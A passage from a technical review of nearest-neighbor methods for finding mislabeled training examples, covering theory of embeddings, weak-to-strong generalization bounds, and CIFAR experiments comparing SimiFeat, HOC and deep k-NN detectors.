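The first two terms are the error from chance in the vote and from distant neighbors, as in the earlier bounds. The third covers both the information lost and the probe's failure to match η. If the probe is close to η on average, η must itself change gradually between most pairs of examples, up to some tolerance. A smaller tolerance means more exceptions, and balancing the two in the proof gives the third term its fourth root.

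For the usual logistic probe, which passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve, L_g is at most a quarter of the length of the weight vector w. So when two embeddings allow equally accurate probes, the one that needs smaller weights should suit neighbor votes better. This comparison requires embeddings of similar scale, because doubling every coordinate halves the weights a probe needs but doesn't change which examples are nearest.

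The bound is weak. If a probe is typically off by 0.1, M is 0.01 and its fourth root is 0.32, before any constants. The third term also doesn't shrink with more data. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (2020) describes the result as a trade-off, in which an embedding can speed up learning but adds a fixed bias.

The theory does better at ranking embeddings. Rimanic and colleagues tested 30 transformations on six image and text datasets, using a single nearest neighbor. The number of dimensions predicted the nearest-neighbor error poorly. On images, the probe's squared error alone predicted it well. On text, some embeddings with similar probe accuracy had noticeably different nearest-neighbor accuracy, and adding the length of w improved the prediction considerably. Some improvement was inevitable, because the researchers fitted the combination of the two measures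 to the same results. But among the best text embeddings with similar probe errors, those with a shorter w had lower nearest-neighbor errors.

### Readable concepts and close examples

Saying that a model represents a concept can mean that a linear probe can predict the concept from the embedding, or that the concept determines which examples are close together. An embedding can have either property without the other. Neighbor votes depend on the second property, but Burns and colleagues' probes for saliency test only the first.

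When four tight clusters sit at the corners of a square and each pair of opposite corners forms one class, a neighbor vote classifies every example correctly, but no straight line gets more than three of the four clusters right. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the related point that a failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because extracting it may require a more complex decoder.

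The opposite case is more worrying for neighbor votes. Suppose an embedding has 1,001 axes. The first is +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, with hardly any spread. The other 1,000 are nuisance axes, which are independent of sentiment and of one another, and each follows a bell curve with variance 1. A probe that uses only the first axis is always right.

That axis has almost no effect on distance. Two reviews of opposite sentiment differ by 2 on it, which adds 4 to their squared distance, while the nuisance axes add about 2,000. For a typical review, this nuisance contribution also varies from one potential neighbor to the next. A nuisance axis on which the review is at x contributes a variance of 2 + 4x², which averages 6. Over 1,000 axes, the variance is about 6,000, so the standard deviation is about 77.

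Among 10,000 reviews, half of them positive, the ten nearest to any given review are those whose nuisance coordinates happen to be unusually similar to its own. Their squared distances are roughly 230 below average, so a difference of 4 has little influence on which reviews these are. Only about 55% of them share the given review's sentiment, compared with 50% for reviews picked at random, and all ten share it about 0.2% of the time. Even when every label is correct, a vote of 11 neighbors is right only about 62% of the time, and 20% label noise lowers that to 58%.

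Stretching the first axis to five times its length would raise the class gap from 4 to 100, and over 99% of a review's ten nearest neighbors would then share its sentiment. The probe would be perfectly accurate with or without the stretch, so we can't tell from its accuracy whether a neighbor vote will work.

Rimanic and colleagues' bound reflects the problem. A logistic probe with a weight of 5 on the first axis has an M of about 0.00005, so the third term is small. But with k = 10 and n = 10,000, the factor (k/n)^(1/d) is 0.993, so more data would barely reduce the second term.

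### Do faster rates help?

A newer result promises much faster learning when few inputs are close to the boundary between classes. Yang, Shafaei and Lan (2026), in *Near-Exponential Convergence Rates for kNN Classification based on Boltzmann Margin*, assume that the share of inputs with an η within t of one half is at most

α × exp(−γ × t^(−β))

for positive constants α, β and γ. With α = 1, γ = 0.1 and β = 1, up to 37% of inputs may have an η within 0.1 of one half, but at most 0.005% may be within 0.01. They also assume that η is smooth, in the sense that it changes by at most a constant times the distance raised to a power v. The excess error of a k-NN vote then falls at least as fast as

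exp(−C × n^(β/(β + 2 + d/v)))

for some constant C, where d is the *intrinsic dimension*. This is roughly the number of directions in which the data really vary, and it may be much smaller than the number of coordinates.

The paper mentions embeddings only in a closing suggestion that practitioners look for a feature space with this kind of margin. Its theorem is not about embeddings, and its experiments use artificial data on a line. The faster rate would apply to an embedding that met the theorem's conditions, but the exponent can be tiny. If β and v are both 1 and the intrinsic dimension is 20, the exponent on n is 1/23. Increasing n from a thousand examples to a million then raises n^(1/23) only from 1.35 to 1.82.

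A clear margin isn't enough when the intrinsic dimension is high, as the nuisance-axes embedding shows. Every review there has a definite class, so η is never near one half, and η is smooth because the classes are well separated on the first axis. But intrinsic dimension counts every direction in which the data vary, including those unrelated to the label. Increasing the number of reviews from 10,000 to 10 million would raise the share of the nearest ten with the right sentiment only from 55% to about 57%. Keeping the original 10,000 reviews but reducing the nuisance axes to 100 would raise it to about 67%.

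Each of these theories either assumes that η is smooth in the embedding or measures how smooth it is. None shows that pretraining will make η smooth for a particular concept. *LeJEPA* (2025), which proposes a way to train encoders without labels, also assumes a smooth label function when it analyzes neighbor votes.

### What governs distance in trained models

Trained networks can have the same imbalance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two independent features of its input, one easy and one hard. The network learned both perfectly, and its last layer, a linear classifier, read both from the same internal vector. But the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in those vectors, and the hard one only about 5%. When plotted along their main directions of variation, the vectors clustered by the easy feature and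 showed little sign of the hard one.

The gap arose partly because the network learned the easy feature first, and it narrowed when the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first. A hard feature can also take several internal forms, which spreads its variance over more directions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which first reported these experiments, found a similar effect when comparing networks by which inputs each one represents with similar internal vectors. By this measure, two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd were less similar to each other than either was to a network that computed only simple features.

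These were mostly small networks with artificial inputs, although Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers. If the pattern holds for large pretrained models, neighbor votes will tend to be weakest on difficult concepts, where people most need help checking labels.

Another problem with language models is that a few coordinates dominate the distances. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) studied the vectors that BERT, GPT-2 and two other models compute for words in context. In the later layers, between one and five of the 768 coordinates largely determined both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance. After a single coordinate was removed from one BERT layer, similarities computed from the rest explained less than 5% of the variation in the original ones. These *rogue dimensions* were related to punctuation and a word's position, and they didn't dominate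 the models' predictions in the same way.

Those models are old, but the problem persists. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) examined nineteen text encoders and traced differences between similarity measures to such dimensions. Training can also target distance directly, as when sentence encoders learn from pairs of texts so that cosine similarity follows meaning. Even then, texts with similar overall meaning may differ on the concept being labeled, as with the reviews of westerns.

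### Changing the distances

A simple remedy for rogue dimensions is to standardize the embedding by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this brought cosine similarities closer to human judgments of word similarity. Standardizing would not change the nuisance-axes embedding, because every coordinate there already has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The problem with that embedding is the number of irrelevant coordinates, and finding the relevant one requires some information about the labels.

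The weak labels can provide it. *Beyond Images* (Zhu, Wang and Liu, 2022) gives a small example of how much the weights matter. The vector (1, 0, 1) is in class 1, the vector (0, 1, 0) is in class 2, and a new vector is (0.8, 1, 0.7). The new vector's cosine similarity is 0.73 to the first and 0.69 to the second, so its nearest neighbor is in class 1. If the third coordinate is mostly irrelevant and gets a weight of 0.1, the similarities become 0.64 and 0.77, and the nearest neighbor is in class 2.

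Their method first transforms the embedding so that its coordinates are uncorrelated. It then estimates how informative each coordinate is about the noisy labels and gives the more informative ones more weight. They prove that, with two classes and flip rates that depend only on the true class and sum to less than 1, one such measure ranks the coordinates in the same order whether it is computed from the noisy labels or the true ones. Given enough labels, the method would pick out the first axis of the nuisance-axes embedding almost immediately.

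In tests on BERT embeddings of text, the method cut the error in estimated flip rates from 0.13 to 0.08 on news topics and from 0.076 to 0.025 on encyclopedia categories, both at the lowest noise level. Reweighting without first removing the correlations helped little.

This reweighting makes the neighbors a less independent check, because the weak labels now help to choose them. Random flips do little harm, since no coordinate predicts them. But if a supervisor labels long reviews as positive regardless of their content, length will predict its labels, and the method will give length more weight. Long reviews will then have other long reviews as neighbors, with the same wrong labels. The proof doesn't cover such errors, which depend on the input.

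## Theory: when the errors come from a weaker model

The bounds for random flips assume that errors are independent. A weak model's errors often aren't independent, because the model computes each label from the input and tends to treat similar inputs alike.

### Scattered and clustered errors

Take 50 truly negative reviews that are close together in the strong model's embedding space. Suppose first that ten of them, chosen at random, have the wrong label. If each review's 11 nearest neighbors are in effect a random draw from the other 49, the vote flags each wrong label 99.8% of the time and each correct label less than 0.5% of the time. It usually finds all ten wrong labels without flagging any correct ones.

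Now suppose all 50 reviews are sarcastic and the weak model labels every one of them positive. Each review has the same label as all its neighbors, so its neighborhood label consistency is 1. The vote flags none of them, and a ranking by consistency puts these 50 wrong labels among the most trustworthy in the dataset.

The two cases can have the same noise rate. In a dataset with five such groups, 20% of the labels are wrong whether each group has ten scattered errors or one group has all 50. The vote's recall is close to 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

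A larger neighborhood helps only if it extends beyond the mislabeled group. Each of the 50 reviews has 49 wrongly labeled neighbors, so at least 50 neighbors must have the correct label, "negative", to outvote them. That requires a neighborhood of at least 99 reviews, which may extend into the positive class.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, object to treating a weak model's errors as random noise, because the chance of an error on any given input is either 0 or 1. But a fixed rule can still produce errors that are scattered across the embedding. For example, if a supervisor mislabeled every review with a prime number of characters, its errors would be predictable, yet they would look random in an embedding that groups reviews by meaning. The vote fails when errors cluster, which happens when the strong model's embedding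 groups inputs by whatever misled the weak model.

### How a student can correct its supervisor

Lang and colleagues ask when a student trained on unfiltered weak labels will correct some of them. They find that this depends on whether wrongly labeled examples have correctly labeled neighbors.

Their analysis considers each true class separately. The *good set* contains the examples whose weak label is right, and the *bad set* contains those whose weak label is wrong. The noise rate within the class, e, must be below one half. Neighbors can be examples within a fixed distance in an embedding, paraphrases of the same text, or any other pairs, as long as the relation holds in both directions. A list of k nearest neighbors doesn't quite qualify, because review A can be on review B's list when B isn't on A's.

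The central condition is *(c, q)-expansion*. It requires that for every set U containing more than a share q of the good examples,

(share of the bad set that neighbors U) > c × (share of the good set that is in U)

If c is 0.8, for example, any half of the good set must have neighbors that make up more than 40% of the bad set. The theorem needs this only when U is a set of good examples that some available student would label correctly and robustly.

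A student is robust at an example if it gives a different label to at most a small share s of the example's neighbors. Earlier theorems of this kind required that, for most inputs, the student give every neighbor the same label as the input. Lang and colleagues need only *average-case robustness*, meaning that the student usually gives an example and a random neighbor the same label. If the two labels differ 1% of the time, at most 10% of examples can have more than 10% of their neighbors labeled differently. This weaker condition requires a stronger form of expansion, which must still hold after removing any share s of the links from U, so it can't depend on a few rare links.

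The argument then has four steps:

1. Take the good examples on which the student is both right and robust. If the student disagrees with the weak label or isn't robust on at most a share 1 − q − e of the class, this set contains more than a share q of the good examples.
2. By expansion, the neighbors of this set include more than c times that share of the bad examples.
3. A robust student gives enough of those neighbors the same label. They have the same true class, so the label is right, and the student has corrected its supervisor.
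4. Every correction is a disagreement with the weak label. For a given number of disagreements, more corrections therefore leave room for fewer mistakes on good examples.

The last step is easiest to see with two classes. Let D be the share of examples on which the student disagrees with the weak label, z the share of bad examples it corrects, and E its true error rate. Then

E = D + e(1 − 2z)

Each correction counts twice, because it removes an inherited error and also accounts for a disagreement that would otherwise be a new mistake. With no corrections, the error is D + e. Expansion guarantees a minimum value of z. If F is the share of examples where the student isn't robust, the resulting bound is

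E ≤ (D − e(2c′ − 1) + 2c′eF) / (1 − 2c′e), where c′ = c/(1 − e + ce)

When c is 1, a student that is robust everywhere and disagrees with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is wrong must make no errors. A student that copied every weak label would have to label good examples differently from their bad neighbors, so it could be robust on at most a fraction q of the good set.

### A check on film reviews

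Lang and colleagues tested the condition on IMDb film reviews. Their weak supervisor was a rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible" and negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and left it unlabeled otherwise. The rule labeled only 6% of reviews. The student was a linear classifier on frozen embeddings from SentenceBERT, a model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together.

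The researchers generated paraphrases to serve as neighbors. If a negative review called a film "an incredible burden", a language model first rewrote it without "incredible", and GPT-4 then added "horrible". This produced a neighbor with the same meaning and a correct weak label. Finding the set with the worst expansion is computationally intractable, so the researchers trained five students on different subsets of the data and took the lowest expansion value.

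| | Truly negative reviews | Truly positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error rate, e | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Expansion from good to bad, c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Highest disagreement with weak labels, D | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound on the student's error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's highest actual error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The calculation correctly predicts that the student will be more accurate than its supervisor on negative reviews, but it doesn't imply an improvement on positive reviews. In terms of z, it implies that the student corrects at least 82% of the wrong labels on negative reviews but only 37% on positive ones. The researchers left out the term for non-robust examples, so the figures in the fourth row are estimates, not guarantees. Averaged over the five runs, the student was also slightly more accurate than its supervisor on positive reviews (69.1% compared with 67.1%), but this gain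 was smaller than the variation between runs.

The student's accuracy depended heavily on the representation. A student that used only word counts copied the rule exactly on the reviews the rule covered and called every other review negative, for an overall accuracy of 50.1%. The student with SentenceBERT embeddings reached 81.8% from the same weak labels, and 89.4% when trained on true labels.

### What a neighbor score needs

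Expansion means, roughly, that wrongly labeled examples have many correctly labeled neighbors. A neighbor score relies on a similar property, but the theorem is about a trained student and doesn't prove that a detector works.

Expansion counts a bad example as reached if it has a single good neighbor in the set, whereas a vote needs a majority. Suppose each of the 50 sarcastic reviews has ten neighbors, one a correctly labeled negative review and the other nine mislabeled. Good-to-bad expansion could be at its maximum, yet every wrong label would have a consistency of 0.9.

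Expansion in the opposite direction, from bad to good, is closer to what a vote needs. It requires each sizable group of wrongly labeled examples to have many correctly labeled neighbors. When c exceeds e/(1 − e), these neighbors outnumber the group. Lang and colleagues measured a c of 0.17 for negative reviews, above the threshold of 0.12, and 0.32 for positive reviews, below the threshold of 0.49. The worst groups they found therefore had about 1.4 correctly labeled neighbors for each mislabeled negative review and about 0.65 for each mislabeled positive one. Even the result for negative reviews doesn't guarantee a correct majority around any particular review.

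The test also supplied a correctly labeled paraphrase of every mislabeled review, whether or not the dataset contained one. A detector can use only the examples already in the dataset, where a mislabeled review's nearest neighbors may be other reviews that contain the same misleading word. The high expansion values are therefore weak evidence of how well a k-NN vote would do on the original reviews.

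If expansion holds among the real neighbors, a robust student would already correct many of the errors, so a filter may add little.

### Examples that connect easy and hard cases

Expansion depends on correctly labeled examples close to the ones the supervisor gets wrong. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, propose that these correctly labeled examples contain two kinds of evidence for the right label, an *easy pattern* that both models can use and a *hard pattern* that only the strong model can use. In film reviews, the word "dreadful" might be an easy pattern and sarcasm a hard one.

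A sarcastic review that also contains "dreadful" is an *overlap* example. The weak model labels it correctly because of the word, and the strong model can learn from it that sarcasm indicates a negative review. The strong model can then correct the labels of *hard-only* examples, whose only clue is sarcasm. *Easy-only* examples, which contain a word like "dreadful" but no sarcasm, have reliable labels, but the strong model can't learn about sarcasm from them. The *overlap density* is the share of examples with both patterns.

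Shin and colleagues adapt the expansion theorem by taking the good examples from the overlap group and the bad ones from the hard-only group. Let e_h be the supervisor's error rate on hard-only examples, D_h the student's disagreement rate with the supervisor there, and E_h its true error rate there. Let D_o and F_o be the shares of correctly labeled overlap examples on which the student disagrees with the label or isn't robust. Then

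E_h ≤ D_h + e_h − 2c × e_h × (1 − D_o − F_o)

If the supervisor is wrong on 30% of hard-only examples, the student disagrees with it on 30% of them, c is 0.9, and D_o and F_o are zero, the student's error is at most 6%. The bound doesn't include the overlap density. The case for more overlap examples rests on experiments and on a separate argument that they are the only usable training data for the hard pattern.

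To find overlap examples without true labels, Shin and colleagues first pick out the examples on which the weak model is least confident and classify them as hard-only. For every other example, they compute the dot product of its vector with each hard-only example's vector and keep the largest absolute value. Examples with high values count as overlap. They set both cut-offs with an automatic method for finding breaks in a series of numbers.

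They tested the idea on 19 language datasets, using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to supervise a linear probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They varied the share of detected overlap examples in the training data from 0% to 100%, and accuracy generally rose with that share. On some datasets the student did worse than its supervisor, on others it did about as well or slightly better, and on the rest it approached the accuracy of training on true labels. Nine datasets labeled by combined rules showed similar patterns.

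Part of the gain may come from cleaner labels, because the added overlap examples replace hard-only ones, on which the weak model is unsure and probably often wrong. In a simulation that separates the two explanations better, adding correctly labeled easy-only examples didn't improve accuracy on hard-only ones, but adding overlap examples did.

An overlap example may be surrounded by hard-only examples with unreliable labels. If the weak model is right on only half of those neighbors, the overlap example's consistency with them is about 0.5 even though its own label is correct. A filter that keeps the most consistent labels could then discard the examples the student would learn most from.

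### Which errors the student inherits

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze both models' representations together. In their setup, each model is a linear function fitted to frozen features, and the labels are numbers. They measure the average squared difference between the predictions of a student trained on weak labels and those of the same model trained on true labels. For large samples, it is approximately

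‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n

Here y is the list of n true labels. P_w is a matrix that approximately keeps the part of any list of labels that the weak model can fit with its main features, and P_s does the same for the strong model. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. So (I − P_w)y is the part of the true labels that the weak model can't fit. P_s picks out the part of that error that the strong model can fit, which is the part the student inherits.

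Each matrix has the form

P = (K/n)(K/n + λI)⁻¹

where K contains the dot products between every pair of examples and λ reflects how strongly training discourages large weights. The main features are the directions for which the sample gives a reliable picture of the whole population, usually those with the most variance.

In one of the paper's examples, the true label y has mean 0 and variance 1. The strong model has a feature equal to y, while the weak model's feature mixes y with an independent random quantity ζ. After training, the weak model predicts about 0.6y + 0.49ζ, so its average squared error is 0.4. Of this, 0.16 comes from shrinking y to 0.6y and 0.24 comes from ζ. The student reproduces only the shrinkage, because its main feature is unrelated to ζ, so its error is 0.16.

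The student achieves this even though it fits the weak labels almost perfectly during training. It has many other features that contain only noise, and it uses them to memorize the ζ part of each training label. Those features have almost no effect on new inputs, so this memorization is called *benign overfitting*.

Xue and colleagues criticize work by Lang and colleagues and by Shin and colleagues for explaining correction only by a student's failure to fit wrong labels. That is a fair criticism of the explanation, but the bound of Lang and colleagues uses disagreement over the whole population, not just the training examples. It therefore doesn't rule out a student that memorizes its training labels and disagrees with its supervisor on new inputs.

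Averaging the weak labels of many neighbors would have much the same effect in this example. The noise features add nearly the same amount to every distance, so neighbors have similar values of y. Averaging their weak labels cancels ζ and leaves about 0.6y. If the same is true of real models, a neighbor score will tend to find the errors least likely to harm the student and miss those the student is most likely to inherit. For instance, a strong model that represents sarcasm well can group sarcastic reviews together and also learn to label them as the weak model does. Researchers have begun to test how often this happens by applying k-NN filters to labels from real weak models.

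Xue and colleagues also use the theory to compare weak supervisors without true labels. They remove y from the formula and compute the *operator norm* of P_s(I − P_w), the most this matrix can stretch any vector. A lower value means the strong model can fit less of what the weak model misses, whatever the labels are.

They tested this metric on 52 language models. In one experiment, 22 embedding models supervised a linear classifier on top of NVIDIA's NV-Embed-v2, using two datasets of moral judgments. In the other, 28 small language models supervised the full fine-tuning of Qwen-7B on science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension. Supervisors with a lower value of the metric generally produced students with fewer errors. The metric also predicted student error among the smaller supervisors in the second experiment, where the size of the supervisors' internal representations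 predicted it poorly.

The metric has four settings, and choosing them requires some true labels. Xue and colleagues chose the settings using half of the embedding models and tested them on the rest. The metric's rank correlation with student error averaged 0.89 on one dataset and 0.67 on the other, where 1 is a perfect match in order. For Qwen-7B, they reported results with the best settings for each dataset, which inflates the result, but even the worst settings they tried gave correlations of around 0.6. The metric can help choose a supervisor, but it gives one number for a whole dataset, so it can't show which labels are wrong.

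## Experiments with planted and human errors in image labels

Researchers have tested neighbor votes most thoroughly on photographs. Most of these tests use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 training images with known true labels, so researchers can check every flagged label. Some experiments plant errors by a rule, while others use labels that contain crowd workers' own mistakes.

### How SimiFeat works

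The SimiFeat detector of Zhu and colleagues trains nothing on the noisy labels. It works as follows:

1. Alter each image at random in the ways that are standard in training image models, such as cropping or mirroring it.
2. Compute an embedding of the altered image with a fixed pretrained model.
3. Find the ten nearest neighbors and record what share of the labels, including the image's own, belongs to each class. This list of shares is the image's *soft label*.
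4. Flag labels by a vote or by a ranking.
5. Repeat the first four steps 21 times, and keep a flag if it comes up in more than half of the rounds.

The random alterations shift each embedding a little, so its neighbors differ from round to round and chance has less effect on the final flags.

SimiFeat-V is the voting version. SimiFeat-R, the ranking version, scores each image by

(share of the given label) / √(sum of the squares of all the shares)

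This is the cosine similarity between the soft label and a vector that has 1 for the given label and 0 for every other class. Zhu and colleagues explain why they prefer it to the plain share with three images that all truly belong to class 1:

| Image | Shares of classes 1, 2 and 3 | Given label | Plain share | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 1 (right) | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 2 (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.55 |
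| C | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 (right) | 0.34 | 0.59 |

Plain share ranks the correct label on image C as the most suspicious. The cosine score instead ranks the label on image B as the most suspicious, because another class has clearly more support there than the given label. The given label on image C has little support, but no other class has more.

SimiFeat-R ranks the images under each given label separately, so it would never compare image B with the other two. But the same problem can arise within one label. An image of class 2 with the wrong label 1 and shares of 0.40, 0.60 and 0 would have the same two scores as image B. With only two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, the cosine score and the plain share always give the same order, so the choice between them doesn't matter.

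### Estimating how many labels to flag

SimiFeat-R bases its cut-off on estimated flip rates. Zhu, Song and Liu estimate these rates from two neighbors per example, using a method they call HOC, for "high-order consensus".

Suppose that half of a dataset belongs to class 1, and that 10% of the labels in class 1 and 40% of those in class 2 are wrong. If every example shares its true class with its two nearest neighbors, label 1 will appear with these frequencies:

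- m₁ = 65% of the time on a single example
- m₂ = 48.5% of the time on both an example and its nearest neighbor
- m₃ = 39.65% of the time on all three

With two classes, simple algebra turns these frequencies into flip rates. The chance of label 1 is a different number in each class, and the two numbers are the solutions of

x² − Sx + P = 0, where S = (m₃ − m₁m₂)/(m₂ − m₁²) and P = Sm₁ − m₂

Here S is 1.3 and P is 0.36, so the solutions are 0.9 and 0.4. The equation doesn't show which number belongs to which class. HOC assumes that the correct label is the most common one within each class, so 0.9 must belong to class 1.

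Bayes' rule then gives the cut-offs. Of all examples, 65% are labeled 1 and 20% are wrongly labeled 1, so 31% of the 1 labels are wrong. Another 35% are labeled 2, and 5% of all examples are wrongly labeled 2, so 14% of the 2 labels are wrong. SimiFeat-R would flag the lowest-scoring 31% of the images labeled 1 and the lowest-scoring 14% of those labeled 2.

Zhu, Song and Liu prove that frequencies of one, two and three labels also determine the flip rates when there are more classes. The proof assumes that neighborhoods are pure, that the correct label is the most likely one, and that no class's label probabilities are a weighted combination of those of the other classes. They estimate the flip rates by adjusting them until the predicted frequencies match the observed ones. On CIFAR-10 with human errors, the absolute errors in the estimates added up to about 0.1 per class across the ten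 possible labels. When they adjusted the training loss for the estimated flip rates, test accuracy rose from 83.5% to 90.6%.

They also estimated separate rates for different regions of the embedding space, in case the supervisor is worse in some than in others. With 60% instance-dependent noise on CIFAR-10, 300 local estimates raised accuracy from 70.7% to 77.4%. On CIFAR-100, where each estimate contains 10,000 rates, local estimates did slightly worse than a single global one.

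HOC's estimate can be wrong in either direction. If every label is correct but the nearest neighbor belongs to another class 10% of the time, neighboring labels agree 90% of the time. Flipping 5.3% of labels at random in a pure embedding gives the same agreement rate, so HOC would tend to report errors that don't exist. Zhu, Wang and Liu developed their reweighting of coordinates for such lower-quality embeddings. HOC also tends to miss errors that neighbors share, because the wrong labels agree with each other.

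The detector can still work well if the estimate is moderately wrong. With a perfect ranking, flagging 20% too few labels would give an F1 of 0.89, and flagging 20% too many would give 0.91.

### F1 scores with features learned without labels

Zhu and colleagues compared SimiFeat with four detectors that train on the noisy labels:

- *Confident learning* flags labels to which a trained network gives low probability, with thresholds that it estimates from the network's predictions.
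- *TracIn* looks for examples that strongly influence the network's own prediction on them, since a network often has to memorize a wrong label.
- *CORES* removes suspect examples as it trains.
- *Deep k-NN*, which Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020) introduced in *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, takes a neighbor vote in the output space of a network trained on the noisy labels.

Every method used a ResNet34. SimiFeat's was trained on the same CIFAR images without labels, using SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar embeddings to altered copies of one image.

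The planted errors were of three types. Symmetric errors moved 60% of labels to random other classes. Class-dependent errors moved 30% of labels to the next class in a fixed order. Instance-dependent errors changed 40% of labels, with the chance of each wrong class depending on a random projection of the image's features. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for detecting the corrupted labels. The first column of scores is calculated by formula for flagging every label.

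| Errors | Flag everything | Confident learning | TracIn | CORES | Deep k-NN | SimiFeat-V | SimiFeat-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, human (16%) | 28 | 55.9 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.2 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 75 | 80.6 | 76.9 | 92.9 | 82.4 | 93.2 | 95.6 |
| CIFAR-10, class-dependent | 46 | 76.5 | 73.5 | 7.7 | 75.2 | 82.5 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-10, instance-dependent | 57 | 62.9 | 58.9 | 87.4 | 63.1 | 81.1 | 82.3 |
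| CIFAR-100, human (40%) | 57 | 64.6 | 61.8 | 3.5 | 57.4 | 73.2 | 74.7 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 75 | 79.0 | 76.7 | 92.3 | 70.7 | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| CIFAR-100, class-dependent | 46 | 53.0 | 48.4 | 0.0 | 56.8 | 65.4 | 62.9 |
| CIFAR-100, instance-dependent | 57 | 50.1 | 49.9 | 9.7 | 63.9 | 74.3 | 73.5 |

SimiFeat did best in six of the eight settings. Its advantage is most impressive on human errors in CIFAR-10, where few labels are wrong and a high F1 is hard to get. Several of the other scores are poor compared with flagging every label. On CIFAR-100, for example, confident learning and TracIn both scored below that baseline for instance-dependent noise, and deep k-NN scored below it for symmetric noise.

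CORES beat SimiFeat in two settings but found almost no label errors in three of the four CIFAR-100 settings. SimiFeat-R was slightly better than SimiFeat-V on CIFAR-10, while on CIFAR-100 each version did better in two settings. SimiFeat-R's ranking lost some of its advantage on CIFAR-100, perhaps because it is harder to estimate a separate cut-off for each of a hundred classes.

### The same features for every method

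SimiFeat differed from the other four detectors in two ways in this comparison. It counted neighbors instead of training a classifier, and it used features that no wrong label had influenced. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison in which every method used the same frozen CLIP features, and the other four detectors trained only a linear layer on top of them.

| Errors | Confident learning | TracIn | CORES | Deep k-NN | SimiFeat-V | SimiFeat-R |
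|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, human (16%) | 69.8 | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.0 | 87.4 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 95.0 | 96.0 | 96.9 | 87.5 | 96.4 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-10, class-dependent | 77.1 | 80.8 | 12.1 | 77.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-10, instance-dependent | 62.9 | 65.0 | 88.9 | 77.4 | 87.1 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-100, human (40%) | 67.6 | 79.3 | 38.5 | 72.3 | 76.3 | 79.2 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 85.7 | 91.0 | 92.3 | 83.0 | 86.9 | 90.5 |
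| CIFAR-100, class-dependent | 62.6 | 63.1 | 7.0 | 65.0 | 73.5 | 68.1 |
| CIFAR-100, instance-dependent | 61.5 | 64.3 | 85.5 | 74.3 | 80.0 | 77.4 |

SimiFeat-R's lead over the best competitor shrank from 18 points to 4 on human errors in CIFAR-10, and TracIn matched it on those in CIFAR-100.

Averaged over the eight settings, SimiFeat-R's lead over TracIn fell from 18 points to 7, and its lead over deep k-NN fell from 15 to 8. As a rough estimate, half or somewhat more of its original advantage over these two methods came from better features that the noisy labels couldn't alter. Its lead over confident learning fell only from 15 points to 12.

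The remaining lead isn't all due to better ranking. TracIn only ranks examples, so Zhu and colleagues gave it thresholds from confident learning, while SimiFeat-R used thresholds from HOC. An F1 score depends on the ranking and the threshold. TracIn might do better with HOC's thresholds, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The comparison between SimiFeat-V and deep k-NN is cleaner because Zhu and colleagues implemented both as the same vote in different spaces. SimiFeat-V measured distances between CLIP embeddings, and deep k-NN measured them between the outputs of the linear layer trained on noisy labels. CLIP embeddings gave higher scores in all eight settings, by 4 to 12 points. But a pretrained embedding also has to represent the right features. SimiFeat-R's score on human errors in CIFAR-10 fell to 60% with one network trained on CIFAR-100 images.

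### Neighbors in a network trained on the noisy labels

Bahri and colleagues used the noisy labels anyway because a network trained for the task brings out the differences between its classes and suppresses other differences, which gives the concept more influence on distance. Their deep k-NN filter trains a preliminary network, then finds each example's neighbors by comparing the network's *logits*, the class scores it computes just before turning them into probabilities. The filter removes every example whose label loses the vote among its neighbors and trains a new network on the rest.

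The method can also use a small set of trusted labels. In that case, it trains one preliminary network on 70% of the trusted examples and another on the same examples plus the noisy data, then compares the two on the remaining 30%. If the noisy data help, it uses them to train the network that supplies the logits.

Bahri and colleagues measured the final network's test error at eleven noise rates from 0 to 1 and compared the areas under the resulting curves, where a smaller area is better. They used 500 neighbors on images and found that the results changed little over a wide range of k. With 5% trusted labels and uniformly random errors, the areas were:

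| Dataset | No filter | Gold Loss Correction | Deep k-NN filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.75 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 4.95 | 1.99 | 1.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.74 | 5.43 | 5.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.29 | 9.59 | 9.57 |

*Gold Loss Correction* uses the trusted labels to estimate the flip rates, then adjusts the training loss. The neighbor filter did slightly better throughout, but on CIFAR-100, training on all the data worked better than either method. Bahri and colleagues suggest that 100-dimensional logits make neighbors harder to use. Another likely reason is that CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so a neighborhood of 500 will usually contain images of other classes.

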